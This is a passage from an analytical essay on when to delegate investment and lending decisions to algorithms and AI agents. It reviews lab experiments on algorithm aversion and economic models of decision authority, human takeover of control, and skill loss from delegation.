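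The investors were much less sensible about performance. Suppose the share has paid €1 four times out of five, so it is probably in the bad state. A manager who now buys the bond has decided well, but if the share then pays €5, that manager's clients earn €2 less than they would have from the share. The experimenters divided each result into skill, meaning the expected payment given what the manager could have known, and luck. Investors responded strongly to luck and showed no detectable response to skill. The most recent blocks influenced them most, and they switched managers about twice as often as someone reasoning perfectly would have.

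Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by whether it was sound when made. Outcome credit misleads trading agents about their own lessons in a similar way. In this experiment, the bias slowed investors down but didn't lead most of them to the worse manager, because the algorithm's small advantage built up in the running totals on their screens. In a real market, such an advantage can take decades to show, as the arithmetic of track records implies, and until then an owner who follows recent returns is mostly responding to luck.

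### Three weeks with a trading algorithm

Both of these experiments took under an hour. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) gave people time to form habits. Their 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three artificial shares three times a day for three weeks, on their own phones or computers. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm that took over in every second session. They could choose between the two for the third week, and only 36.7% chose the algorithm.

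The researchers varied the algorithm in two ways. An active version bought or kept shares that were likely to rise and sold or avoided those that were likely to fall. A passive version made no trades at all, which at least stopped people from making bad ones. Some participants could override the algorithm's decisions and others couldn't. Among those who had used it in the week just before they chose, adoption was as follows:

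| | Could not override | Could override |
|---|---|---|
| Passive algorithm | 19.0% | 31.6% |
| Active algorithm | 41.2% | 50.0% |

People preferred the better algorithm and also preferred to keep a veto. But among participants who had used the algorithm in the first week and then traded alone, its design made little difference. Gaudeul and Giannetti attribute this to short memories.

Participants were more likely to adopt the algorithm if it had performed well or if they had done poorly when trading alone. Among the quarter of participants whose algorithm had done worst, 25% adopted it, compared with 41% of the quarter whose algorithm had done best. Among the quarter who had been least successful trading alone, 46% adopted it, compared with 31% of the most successful quarter.

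Much of this was a response to luck. Even the active algorithm was right only 54.8% of the time, against 50% for doing nothing. It made roughly 30 decisions in its week, so its success rate had a standard error of about 9 percentage points, nearly twice its true advantage, and many participants saw it perform poorly despite that advantage.

Participants with the worst trading habits were somewhat less likely to adopt an algorithm. Gaudeul and Giannetti measured the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. This was the wrong strategy in their market, because a share that had just risen was more likely to rise again. The quarter of participants who showed the effect least adopted an algorithm 41% of the time, compared with 32% for the quarter who showed it most.

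The veto was popular, but participants who had it traded worse than those who had to accept the algorithm's decisions. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored trading from −1 (always the wrong choice) to 1 (always the right one). In the first week, participants trading alone scored 0.02, those with an active algorithm they could override scored 0.32, and those with one they couldn't override scored 0.55. Participants with the veto overruled about a fifth of the algorithm's decisions.

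Together, those scores and the adoption rates suggest that a veto can lower the average gain even though it attracts more people. The locked version raised the score by about 0.53 and attracted 41.2% of people, for an average gain of 0.22 across everyone offered it. The version with a veto raised the score by 0.30 and attracted 50%, for an average gain of 0.15. These averages assume that people who choose an algorithm override it as often as people who were given one, and they may well override it less.

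### Advice from language models

Recent experiments with language models have usually given people one piece of advice from an adviser with no track record. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could change their own. Half saw a risky, concentrated portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious, diversified one from GPT-4o. Both models used the same product information, and participants didn't know which one had advised them.

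After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of them moved about halfway towards the recommendation. As a result, the final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

Participants gave a lot of weight to their own first choice, so they did not defer fully. But the advice changed how much risk they took without detectably improving their Sharpe ratios. Someone who happened to get the model that recommended more risk would have ended up with a riskier retirement portfolio for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. The experiment was in spring 2024, and both models are now old. People may follow advice from newer models more closely, especially if they have used them for other things.

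Antoniou tested whether people rate an answer lower because it comes from a machine. Participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, after learning that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not systematically favour the economists' answers.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether good results produce trust. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and said they could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. Three groups had an AI adviser and one had a human. After choosing an amount and rating their trust, participants read that five years had passed. A randomly chosen half read that the adviser had made a gain of 10% a year, and the other half read of a loss of 3% a year.

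Trust differed substantially between the two halves. Participants were randomly assigned which result to read, so the results must have caused the difference. They had some reason to be cautious, because the story attributed the gain or loss to both the state of the market and the adviser's strategy.

Information about how the AI worked had much less effect. One of the AI advisers came with a certificate from a well-known testing agency, and another with a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's goals and attitude to risk. Neither had a detectable effect on trust or on the amount invested. The human adviser received an average of €59,700 in imaginary money and the three AI advisers about €54,100, so a modest preference for the human remained.

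None of these experiments used an adviser that improved as people watched, although that is what the first two links of the chain describe. Visible learning might matter. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites work by Berger and colleagues suggesting that people drop an algorithm after an error partly because they doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. An agent that writes a note after each losing trade would probably ease that doubt, and could do so even if the note contained a false lesson. However, the students in Mannheim already thought that algorithms were slightly better than human managers at adapting their approach.

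### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because people had different alternatives to the machine. When they could forecast or trade for themselves, as in the experiments by Filiz and colleagues and by Gaudeul and Giannetti, few chose the machine at first or only a minority chose it by the end. When the alternative was another person, about half or more chose the machine. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) found the same with 550 people from the general population in Sweden. After making 25 investment decisions, they could replace their own choices with those of an agent. They were most likely to delegate to an algorithm, less likely to delegate to a finance professional whose pay depended on the client's result, and least likely to delegate to a professional on a fixed payment.

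This can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion even when the human forecaster was a stranger. But their participants chose only once, after at most 15 forecasts, while the Mannheim investors chose ten times. The share of investors choosing the algorithm fell in the first few blocks, then recovered. If the experiment had stopped after the fifth block, it might have shown mild algorithm aversion.

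People don't always use an algorithm more as they gain experience with it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competed as sellers and could let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45% and 86% of them did, depending on the version and stage of the experiment, but use fell as they played more games. A seller's profit also depends on what the other seller does, so it is hard to tell afterwards what the algorithm contributed, whereas the forecasting students could see this on their screens after every round.

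Fees are easier to judge than performance because clients know them for certain in advance. Nearly all the Mannheim investors switched for a €2 difference in fees, but many did not switch after a €2 difference in results. That was reasonable, since a difference in results might not recur. An agent with low fees could therefore win customers well before anyone can tell whether it is any good.

People are also more willing to use a machine if they can change what it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. The sellers were also more likely to adopt the pricing algorithm when it only recommended a price than when it set the price itself. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that adjusting a prediction gives people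 a sense of control and perhaps of ownership over the final decision. An approval button or an override may therefore help a broker get customers to accept the product, whether or not they later use that control.

### Deference and reasoned delegation

A person who leaves every decision to a machine may have made a careful and sensible choice to delegate. For example, a student in the share-price experiment who uses the computer in all 40 rounds defers to it by accepting each forecast without checking it. But the student chooses to do this based on a success rate that he or she knows and has good reason to believe. Checking the forecasts would take 160 multiplications and, if the student made no mistakes, would give the same results.

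An investor in Mannheim might pick the algorithm because it had a lucky block. A record of who delegated what can't distinguish this choice from one based on the algorithm's skill, and both earn the same money, but this investor would also have picked a worse manager if it had had a lucky block.

People's reasons for changing their minds help show whether they are deferring to a machine or delegating to it for good reasons. Someone who has delegated for good reasons should reconsider if the fee goes up, the task changes or the developer replaces the model, but shouldn't care much about one bad week. By this test, the investors in Mannheim reasoned well about fees and badly about results. Participants in the study by Tausch and colleagues ignored a proof about how the adviser behaved and were swayed by a single outcome. An owner who raises an agent's budget after three good months without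 asking what risks it took is probably closer to deference than to reasoned delegation, even if the agent turns out to be good.

People sometimes delegate for reasons unrelated to how well the machine performs. In the Swedish experiment, people more inclined to shift blame onto others were more likely to delegate. People who made better decisions themselves delegated less. In *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2021) found in laboratory experiments that access to a robo-adviser reduced the disposition effect. They suggest that investors find it less painful to admit a loss and sell when they can partly blame the adviser. If so, being able to blame the adviser improves their decisions, but it could also keep them with one that earns them nothing extra.

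### Students, small stakes and real savings

The share-price, fund-manager and three-week trading experiments relied mainly on students playing for small sums. The investors in Mannheim earned about €17 on average, and participants in Pisa about €18 for three weeks of trading. Nobody could lose their own savings. The experiments therefore can't show whether people risking their own savings would study an agent's record more carefully or be more frightened by its first large loss.

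In a representative German survey from 2019, 29% of 2,061 adults had heard of investment algorithms. Of those, 48% said they would choose an algorithm over a human fund manager to manage €20,000. The figure was 60% among people aged 18 to 24 and 46% among those aged 55 and over, so age seems to matter less than one might expect. But only 7% said they had money with a robo-adviser. The British survey of 2026 found a similar gap between intention and behaviour. People who already have a bank adviser or a fund may just leave their money where it is.

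Evidence from real accounts supports some of the laboratory findings. A 2017 study by Harvey and colleagues found that hedge funds that trade by algorithm attracted less new money than funds run by human judgment, although the two performed similarly. This looks like algorithm aversion among investors with far more at stake than the students in laboratory studies, but they may have had other reasons. For example, an automated strategy may be hard to explain to a board.

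Field research on robo-advice is more favourable to the machine. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Rossi and Utkus in which robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted performance, most of all for investors who had been poorly diversified. But the people who most need help may not sign up. Gaudeul and Giannetti cite work by D'Acunto and colleagues, who found that investors who adopted a robo-adviser had fewer behavioural biases and traded more than those who didn't. The participants in Pisa showed a similar pattern.

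People also don't necessarily stop paying attention once they have an automated adviser. When employee savings plans introduced robo-advice, employees looked at their investments more and traded more, according to a study by Bianchi and Brière that Choi and colleagues cite. The adviser was new to them, however, and their attention may have faded later.

The preference for an algorithm over a human professional probably extends beyond students, since it also appeared in the Swedish general population. The gradual learning that Filiz and colleagues observed is less likely to extend to savers who use trading agents. The students knew the computer's true success rate and could see after every round what ignoring it had cost them. A saver has only a short, noisy record, often with nothing to compare it to, and may take much longer to recognise a good agent or give up on a bad one.

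## When does it pay to give the machine the final decision?

An owner can be right to leave a decision to an employee even if a machine would find the best option more often. People work harder on a decision when it is theirs to make, and that extra work may be worth more to the owner than the machine's greater accuracy. This reasoning comes from a theory about bosses and subordinates that predates today's AI.

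### Bosses and subordinates

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. The boss's favourite would earn her a profit of B, and the subordinate's would give him a private benefit of b, such as easier work or better career prospects. Some projects are so bad that anyone who can't tell the projects apart should choose none.

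The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how far the boss and subordinate agree. The boss gets αB if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and the subordinate gets βb if the boss's favourite does. With α = 0.9, the boss loses only a tenth of her profit when the subordinate gets his way.

Both can investigate, which takes time and effort. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss has formal authority and knows the projects, she picks her own favourite. If she knows nothing, she should approve whatever he proposes, because an expected gain of αB is better than nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, if she has time to look into 20% of decisions and he knows the answer 80% of the time, he effectively makes 64% of the decisions.

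On this account, a client who signs an adviser's list unread may be acting sensibly, provided the adviser knows more and wants roughly the same thing. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give the subordinate more real authority while the boss keeps the formal right to decide. She may have too many people to supervise, too little time before the decision is due, or a need for other superiors to agree before she can step in. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the point about overload to machines, arguing that if human judgment gets worse as people monitor more settings, the machine ends up with real authority once there are enough settings. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

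The boss can also give up the formal right to decide, so that she can't overrule the subordinate. She loses control over which project goes ahead, but he investigates harder because he no longer risks finding a good project and seeing her choose a different one.

### Replacing the boss's research with a machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an owner who has both an employee and a machine. The machine now investigates in the owner's place. With probability E, it finds out what every project is worth, at no extra cost, and picks the owner's favourite. E is the machine's reliability, and everyone knows its value.

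The owner first gives the final decision to either the employee or the machine. The employee then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks the final decision reports its findings, and the other chooses. If the employee has the final decision ("human authority"), the payoffs are

owner = eαB + (1 − e)EB

employee = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

The employee succeeds with probability e and picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the machine's suggestion, if it has one. The last term, g(e), is what the effort costs her. If the machine has the final decision ("machine authority"), the payoffs are

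owner = EB + (1 − E)eαB

employee = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Now the employee's findings matter only when the machine has found nothing.

She adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that little more, her effort satisfies

human authority: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

machine authority: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

If the person has the final decision, a successful investigation gets her b instead of the Eβb she could expect from following the machine. If the machine has the final decision, her investigation is wasted whenever the machine has an answer. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder when the machine decides, and she works less hard if β is below 1. In both cases, a better machine makes her try less, because her work is needed less often. Athey and colleagues compare this drop in effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

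### A worked example

Suppose the owner of an investment firm employs an analyst to choose investments. Let α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and B = b = 1, and let the cost of effort be g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e. The analyst's effort is then 1 − 0.5E if she has the final decision and 1 − E if the machine has it.

With a machine that finds the answer half the time, the analyst's effort is 0.75 under human authority and 0.5 under machine authority. The owner gets

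human authority: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

machine authority: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725

The same calculation for other machines gives:

| Reliability E | Analyst's effort, human authority | Analyst's effort, machine authority | Owner's payoff, human authority | Owner's payoff, machine authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
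| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.836 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

At E = 0.8 the machine finds an answer more often than the analyst does (80% against 60%), and its answers suit the owner better than hers. The owner should still leave her in charge. The two arrangements are equally good when

0.9 − 0.45E + 0.5E² = 0.9 − 0.8E + 0.9E²

which gives E = 0.35/0.4 = 0.875. Above that, the machine should decide.

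The owner could also do without the machine and get 0.90. A machine with the final decision beats that only if E is above 8/9, or about 0.89, while one that only advises needs E above 0.90. So in this example the owner should never use the machine as an adviser, but should do without it when E is below 8/9 and give it the final decision when E is higher.

That odd result depends on an analyst who always finds the answer when she works alone. Suppose she has less at stake, with b = 0.6. Without a machine she finds the answer 60% of the time and the owner gets 0.54. Now a machine is useful as an adviser however unreliable it is, and at E = 0.5 it raises the owner's payoff to 0.68. The point at which the machine should take over doesn't move, because b cancels out of the comparison. For this effort cost, and α greater than β, it is

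E at the switch = (2α − αβ − 1) / (α − β)

The working paper gives a different special case, in which the machine should decide whenever αβ is at most 1. Because αβ never exceeds 1, the employee would never keep the final decision. This rule doesn't follow from the paper's effort conditions, which favour the employee by 0.80 to 0.725 at E = 0.5. The printed formula seems to invert the ratio of the two efforts. The paper's general argument doesn't depend on this formula.

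The model's assumptions are more worrying than the slip. It assumes that a machine with E = 0.95 has no answer 5% of the time and that everyone can see when this happens, but a trading agent that has misread the market will usually place an order anyway. The model also assumes that an employee who has done the research makes a good choice, but in the Pisa trading experiment, people's overrides made the results worse. Direct workplace evidence on how to divide decisions between people and AI is also scarce. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) counts only nine pieces.

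### Abrupt switches and gradual shifts

At E = 0.875, a slight improvement in the machine changes the best arrangement from giving the analyst the final say on every decision of this kind to giving the machine the final say on all of them. At that point, the analyst's effort drops from 0.56 to 0.125.

The machine's real authority rises more gradually up to that point. Under human authority, the machine's choice goes ahead whenever the machine has an answer and the analyst doesn't. In the example, that is 12.5% of decisions at E = 0.5 and 38% at E = 0.875. After the switch, the share jumps to 87.5%.

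The owner could make the jump less abrupt with a lottery. If a coin toss after the analyst finished her research decided whose choice counted, she would still have a reason to work, and at E = 0.875 the owner would get 0.899 instead of 0.889. Athey and colleagues don't consider this, and few firms are likely to settle investment decisions this way. So if formal authority passes to machines gradually, it is more likely because decisions differ and people learn about the machine slowly.

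Decisions differ in how well the employee's preferences match the owner's. With β = 0.5, the switch comes at these points:

| α, the share of the owner's best profit that the employee's choice brings | Reliability at which the machine should take over |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 (a perfect machine) |

If a firm faced all five kinds of decision equally often, the share of its decisions made by the machine would rise in steps from zero to 80% as the machine improved from 0.2 to 0.95, although each kind of decision changes hands only once. The machine would take over early where employees have an interest of their own, such as when they choose between funds that pay them different commissions. Employees would keep the decisions where they want what the owner wants until the machine was nearly perfect.

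Learning has a similar effect. Owners don't know E, so they estimate it from results. Each owner may hand over a given kind of decision in one step, when their estimate passes the threshold, but owners will do this at different times because they have seen different results. A broker looking at all its customers would see a smooth rise in the number of decisions handed over.

### Why an owner might want a worse machine

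In the worked example, installing a poor machine and putting it in charge lowers the owner's payoff. The payoff falls from 0.90 with no machine to 0.72 with a machine whose reliability is 0.44, then rises as reliability increases further. Below 0.44, each improvement in the machine loses the owner more through reduced effort than it gains through good decisions.

Athey and colleagues show that the owner always prefers a better machine if the employee's interests are far enough from the owner's, or if her effort doesn't respond much to the machine's quality. Otherwise the owner may prefer a machine that is less reliable than it could be. With the effort cost in the example, the payoff curve is U-shaped and its highest point is always at one end, so an owner who doesn't prefer the best machine prefers no machine at all. An owner would choose a mediocre machine if the employee's effort held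 up until the machine reached a certain quality and then dropped sharply.

Under human authority, the owner may gain from a machine whose suggestions the employee dislikes. With b = 0.6 for the analyst and E = 0.5 for the machine, her effort is 0.45 and the owner gets 0.68 if the machine always suggests the owner's favourite project. If it instead suggests projects worth only 0.9 to the owner and a tenth of b to the analyst, she has more reason to find something better herself, so her effort rises to 0.57 and the owner gets 0.71.

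Athey and colleagues use these results to define four types of AI. *Replacement AI* has the final decision and should be as good as possible, while *unreliable AI* has the final decision but works below its best to keep people alert. *Augmentation AI* advises a human decision-maker and should be as good as possible. *Antagonistic AI* also advises, but with a bias that motivates the human to do the work. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school based on an interview with Athey, describes software that ranks loan applications and leaves the lending decision to staff, which is augmentation. This model alone does not justify building an antagonistic loan system, because the gain in the example is small and depends on knowing how employees respond to a biased machine, and in lending the bias would affect applicants.

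This argument applies only to people who work for somebody else. Savers who manage their own money make the effort themselves and get its full benefit. With α = β = 1 and the same effort cost, a saver's payoff is E + (1 − E)²/2 whether the machine advises or decides, and it rises as the machine improves. Savers therefore don't need to keep the final decision to solve an incentive problem of this kind. There are still other reasons to keep it, including the risk of losing the skill to take over later.

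### What a trial is worth

An owner who doesn't know how good a machine is can pay to find out. Suppose a trial costs 1 now and has a 40% chance of revealing that the machine would gain the owner 3 a year for the next five years. If it reveals no gain, the owner goes back to the old arrangement. On average the trial is worth

0.4 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 5

or about 4.2 if the owner discounts later gains by 5% a year. Without discounting, it would be worth running even if the chance of success were only 7%.

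So delegating can pay before the machine is better, or before anyone has reason to think it is. Suppose that in the other 60% of cases the machine would lose the owner 3 a year. An owner who handed over decisions for five years without a trial would lose 3 on average. The same machine is still worth trying out, because the owner keeps the gains and can stop before most of the losses.

This depends on the trial giving the right answer. If it is right 80% of the time, whether the machine is good or bad, its value drops from 5 to

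0.4 × 0.8 × 15 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2

If the trial is right only 60% of the time, a good result raises the chance that the machine is good from 40% to 50%. The owner gains nothing on average by acting on that result, and has spent 1 on the trial without benefit.

A year's trial of a share-picking agent is nearer the bad end of this range. Suppose a good agent's lead over an index fund has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a bad agent's has −0.5. After one year, the sign of the lead correctly shows which kind of agent it is about 69% of the time, so the trial is worth about 0.4. A lender's randomised comparison of two scoring models is almost certain to give the right answer once the loans have run their course, so it is worth nearly the full 5, minus the cost of waiting.

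A trial can also give a false impression of the employee. In the worked example, the analyst works less while the machine is in charge, and at E = 0.875 her findings decide only 1.6% of cases. She would have decided 56% if she had been in charge, so an owner who judged her by the trial might wrongly conclude that she had little to contribute.

### Three recent models

Three models published since December 2025 go further and let authority change as evidence comes in. Depending on the model, the owner adjusts who makes the next decision, how much weight the machine's recommendation gets, or who is temporarily in control.

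*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense to delegate to an AI whose values and beliefs are both uncertain. In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. If she decides, she should always open it, for an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box doesn't contain, and if he wanted what Alice wants, this would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is either 4 higher than Alice's or 3 lower, so he sometimes opens boxes that she would leave shut and leaves boxes shut that she would open. If Bob decides, her average is 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different interests lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

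Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person who would leave *every* decision to an AI must expect that, once they know what it believes and values, they will agree almost completely with its preferences. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. A misaligned AI may be good enough if it is more accurate than the person or has access to better opportunities.

Herrmann and colleagues then sketch how someone could learn whether to delegate, treating the choice as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each round, the person either decides or delegates, sees the reward and updates the average for that option. A standard rule adds a bonus to the average of the option tried less often, then picks the option with the higher total. In preliminary simulations, this rule settled on the better option. They call the result unsurprising because they assume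 that both options have a fixed average reward. An agent that learns, or a market that changes, would break that assumption. They add that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high, since a saver can't afford many failed experiments with a pension.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces the choice between human and machine with a blend:

decision carried out = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation

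The reference is a process that the firm has already validated, such as an established portfolio model. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the firm adjusts it as it uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the state of the market. The weight tends to fall when those beliefs are uncertain, change abruptly or point to large losses. The AI's stated confidence doesn't affect the weight by itself. A blend allows authority to shift gradually even for a single kind of decision, which Athey and colleagues' model rules out. It suits portfolios, where a firm can take 30% of the position the AI suggests, but not mortgage applications, which a bank must either approve or reject.

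Dixon tested the policy in simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI:

| Simulated AI | Annual growth, reference | Annual growth, AI alone | Annual growth, blend | Largest fall, AI alone | Largest fall, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Good, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
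| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The blend protects well against an AI that fails, but the reference process alone did about as well in that case. With a perfect AI, the same caution reduced annual growth by 2.8 percentage points.

Dixon also replayed historical prices with stored AI recommendations, some of which he had deliberately made worse. With the most reliable version, the AI alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.56 and the blend had 0.39. In another test, he improved the AI's evidence step by step. The policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as he intended, but the blend's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon says the tests are meant to check whether authority moves as the theory predicts, not to find a profitable strategy. Before using the policy with real money, a firm would still want to know why results got worse as the AI's evidence improved and its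 weight rose.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model errors that come in clusters. An agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the misreading, so one mistake makes others more likely. The paper uses a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident raises the rate of further incidents and the effect then fades. For example, suppose an agent normally makes one error per 100 hours, and each error adds 5 per 100 hours to that rate, an increase that halves every five hours. Two errors in quick succession then raise the rate to about 11 per 100 hours. Ten hours later, if nothing else has gone wrong, the rate has fallen to 3.5.

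Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulation to train a policy for how urgently a supervisor should take control, how carefully to check the work and how soon to hand control back. Human control costs more but reduces knock-on errors, and each handover adds a cost. The policy scored better than leaving either the AI or the human in control throughout. A version without the detailed record of when incidents happened did worse than the full policy, and when the human started in control, that version also did worse than never handing over.

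The simulated policy depends heavily on its assumptions. When the AI started in control, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few further errors, 46% in the standard case and 74% if they triggered many. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14%. With higher handover fees, the policy kept the starting controller, human or AI, in place for longer.

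Yan and colleagues used real records only to test whether past incidents help to predict new ones. Past incidents do seem to help in logs of coding agents and in a benchmark of AI agents doing multi-step tasks, but none of these records is about finance. The model assumes that human checking breaks up the clusters of incidents and that the supervisor sees each incident as it happens. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that sends an order of the wrong size, but a lender may not notice a run of bad loans for a year or more.

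No one has tested any of the three models with real people who give an AI control of real money and take it back. The simulations show that each method can work when its assumptions hold. They don't show how much weight an owner should give a particular agent, because that depends on quantities the owner would first have to measure.

### Prediction and judgment

In all the calculations based on Athey and colleagues' basic model, a machine that finds an answer picks exactly what the owner would want. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They separate *prediction* (using known information to generate new information) from *judgment* (working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation). They regard recent advances in AI as advances in prediction and assume that only humans can supply judgment.

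Their example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. Unless the bank is certain either way, it has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. Suppose a fraud costs the bank $500 and a wrongly refused payment costs $20 in annoyance and lost business. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 3.8% chance of being fraudulent. If the customer is abroad and a refusal would leave them without a hotel room, the bank might put the cost of a wrong refusal at $100, which raises the threshold to 16.7%. If the machine correctly estimates the chance of fraud at 10% in both cases, the bank should refuse the first payment and approve the second.

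Giving the machine the final decision can stop being worthwhile if the machine misjudges what the owner wants. In the case of the first analyst, with b = 1, if the machine slightly misunderstands the owner's wishes, its choices might be worth 0.9 to the owner, the same as the analyst's. At E = 0.95, the owner gets 0.88 with the analyst in charge and 0.86 with the machine in charge. The analyst should keep the final decision at any reliability below perfect, because the machine no longer makes up for her lost effort by choosing better for the owner. Testing how often the machine finds an answer would not reveal this misunderstanding.

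The main argument for leaving some financial decisions to people is that the right choice depends on what they value as well as on the forecast. A machine may forecast the range of returns on a portfolio better than any adviser, but whether a couple should accept a one-in-ten chance of retiring three years late, in return for a good chance of a larger pension, depends on how much those three years matter to them.

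A machine might be able to learn judgment from past choices. If a bank's staff have always approved payments with a fraud risk below 4% and refused those above it, they have in effect treated a fraud as 24 times as bad as a wrongly refused payment, and a program can work out that ratio from the records. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers the reward that would explain the behaviour it observes. Herrmann and colleagues consider such methods essential when people have to infer what an agent values. Agrawal and colleagues based their assumption on the view that AI could not yet infer human preferences beyond simple experiments in closed settings. They presented the work in 2017, before chatbots could ask clients about their plans in ordinary language.

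Learned judgment probably works well for decisions that a bank's staff have made thousands of times and can correct when they go wrong. It is weaker for a household's largest decisions, which come up once or twice in a lifetime and leave few past choices to learn from. Past choices also contain mistakes. A program that studied the investors in Mannheim, who switched managers after lucky results, might infer that they valued recent luck for its own sake. A saver who has never lived through a 40% fall in the market has made no choice that shows how they would feel about one, and may not know if asked.

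## Why is authority hard to take back?

An owner who stops trusting a trading agent can close its account, and a bank can switch off a scoring model. This restores formal authority at once, but real authority returns only if somebody can still make the decisions well. Four things can prevent that: people lose skills they don't practise, nobody knows any longer how well a person would have decided, the organisation lets go of the staff and routines it needs to make the decisions itself, and competitors who delegate make it expensive to keep decisions with people.

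### Skill and delegation as a loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a long run of similar tasks, does some of them and leaves the rest to a machine. The person's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The delegation level p is the share of tasks left to the machine, whose own skill is a. Two equations give the rates of change:

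change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the skill the person gains from practice, which is larger when they do more of the tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The term Δpθ is the skill they lose through disuse, and Δ sets how strong that decay is. The second equation compares the average loss from the person's work, (1 − θ)², with the loss from the machine's. If the person does worse than the machine, they delegate more, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep p and θ between 0 and 1.

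If a person always delegated the same share of tasks, their skill would settle at a single level. With a decay strength of 2, that level is 0.82 for someone who delegates 10% of tasks and 0.33 for someone who delegates half. But if the person adjusts how much they delegate based on results, these intermediate skill levels don't last. Someone slightly worse than the machine delegates more, practises less and gets worse still, while someone slightly better does the opposite. The only stable outcomes are perfect skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

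Between them lies a *saddle point*, where neither quantity changes. It resembles the top of a mountain pass, where a ball could rest but a nudge would send it down one side or the other. The person's skill there equals the machine's, and practice exactly balances decay:

θ = a and p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

With a machine skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the saddle point lies at a delegation level of 1/3. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% of tasks gains more skill from practice than they lose. Their skill rises above the machine's, so they delegate less and eventually do everything themselves. If they delegate 40% instead, their skill falls below the machine's and they end up delegating everything. The boundary between these outcomes passes through the saddle point and is lower for people with less skill, so beginners can delegate very little without ending up delegating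 everything.

With a machine skill of 0.8, the saddle point moves to 0.2/1.8, or 1/9. The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% is now in the region that ends in lost skill. They would have no reason to delegate less until their own skill exceeded 0.8. A skill of 0.8 is also harder to maintain than one of 0.5, because there is less to gain from practice and more to lose from disuse. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better machine never shrinks the region that ends in lost skill, whatever skill a person starts with.

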